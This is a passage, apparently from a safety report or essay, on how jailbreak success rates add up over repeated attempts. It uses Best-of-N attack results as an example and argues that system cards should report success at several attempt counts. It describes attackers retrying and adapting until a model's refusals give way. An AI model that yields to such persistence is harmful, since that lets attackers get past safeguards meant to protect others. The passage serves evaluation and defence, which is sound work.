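Real attempts are rarely independent in this way, partly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half of all requests succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of the requests. For a given average, differences between requests always reduce the success rate over repeated attempts.

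The Best-of-N results show this effect. If all requests were equally hard and the calls independent, a success rate of 43.5% after five calls would mean about 10.8% per call, and the attack would fail on only about one request in 90,000 after 100 calls. It actually failed on eight of the 200 requests (4%). The attack succeeded quickly on most requests, but a few were much harder.

Attempts can also influence one another. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating a refused prompt will not help. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on later attempts. The provider can also learn from the attempts, and if it closes the account after ten of a planned 100, the attacker cannot use that account for the rest.

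Readers of a system card, the report in which a developer describes the safety tests of a new model, cannot work out the risk from repeated attempts if the card gives only the success rate for single ones. A rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, or that one request in 100 always works and the rest never do. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker would have succeeded on about 63% of requests in the first case and 1% in the second. To distinguish these cases, developers have to report the success rate for several numbers of attempts on the same request, and state whether the attacker could adapt between them.
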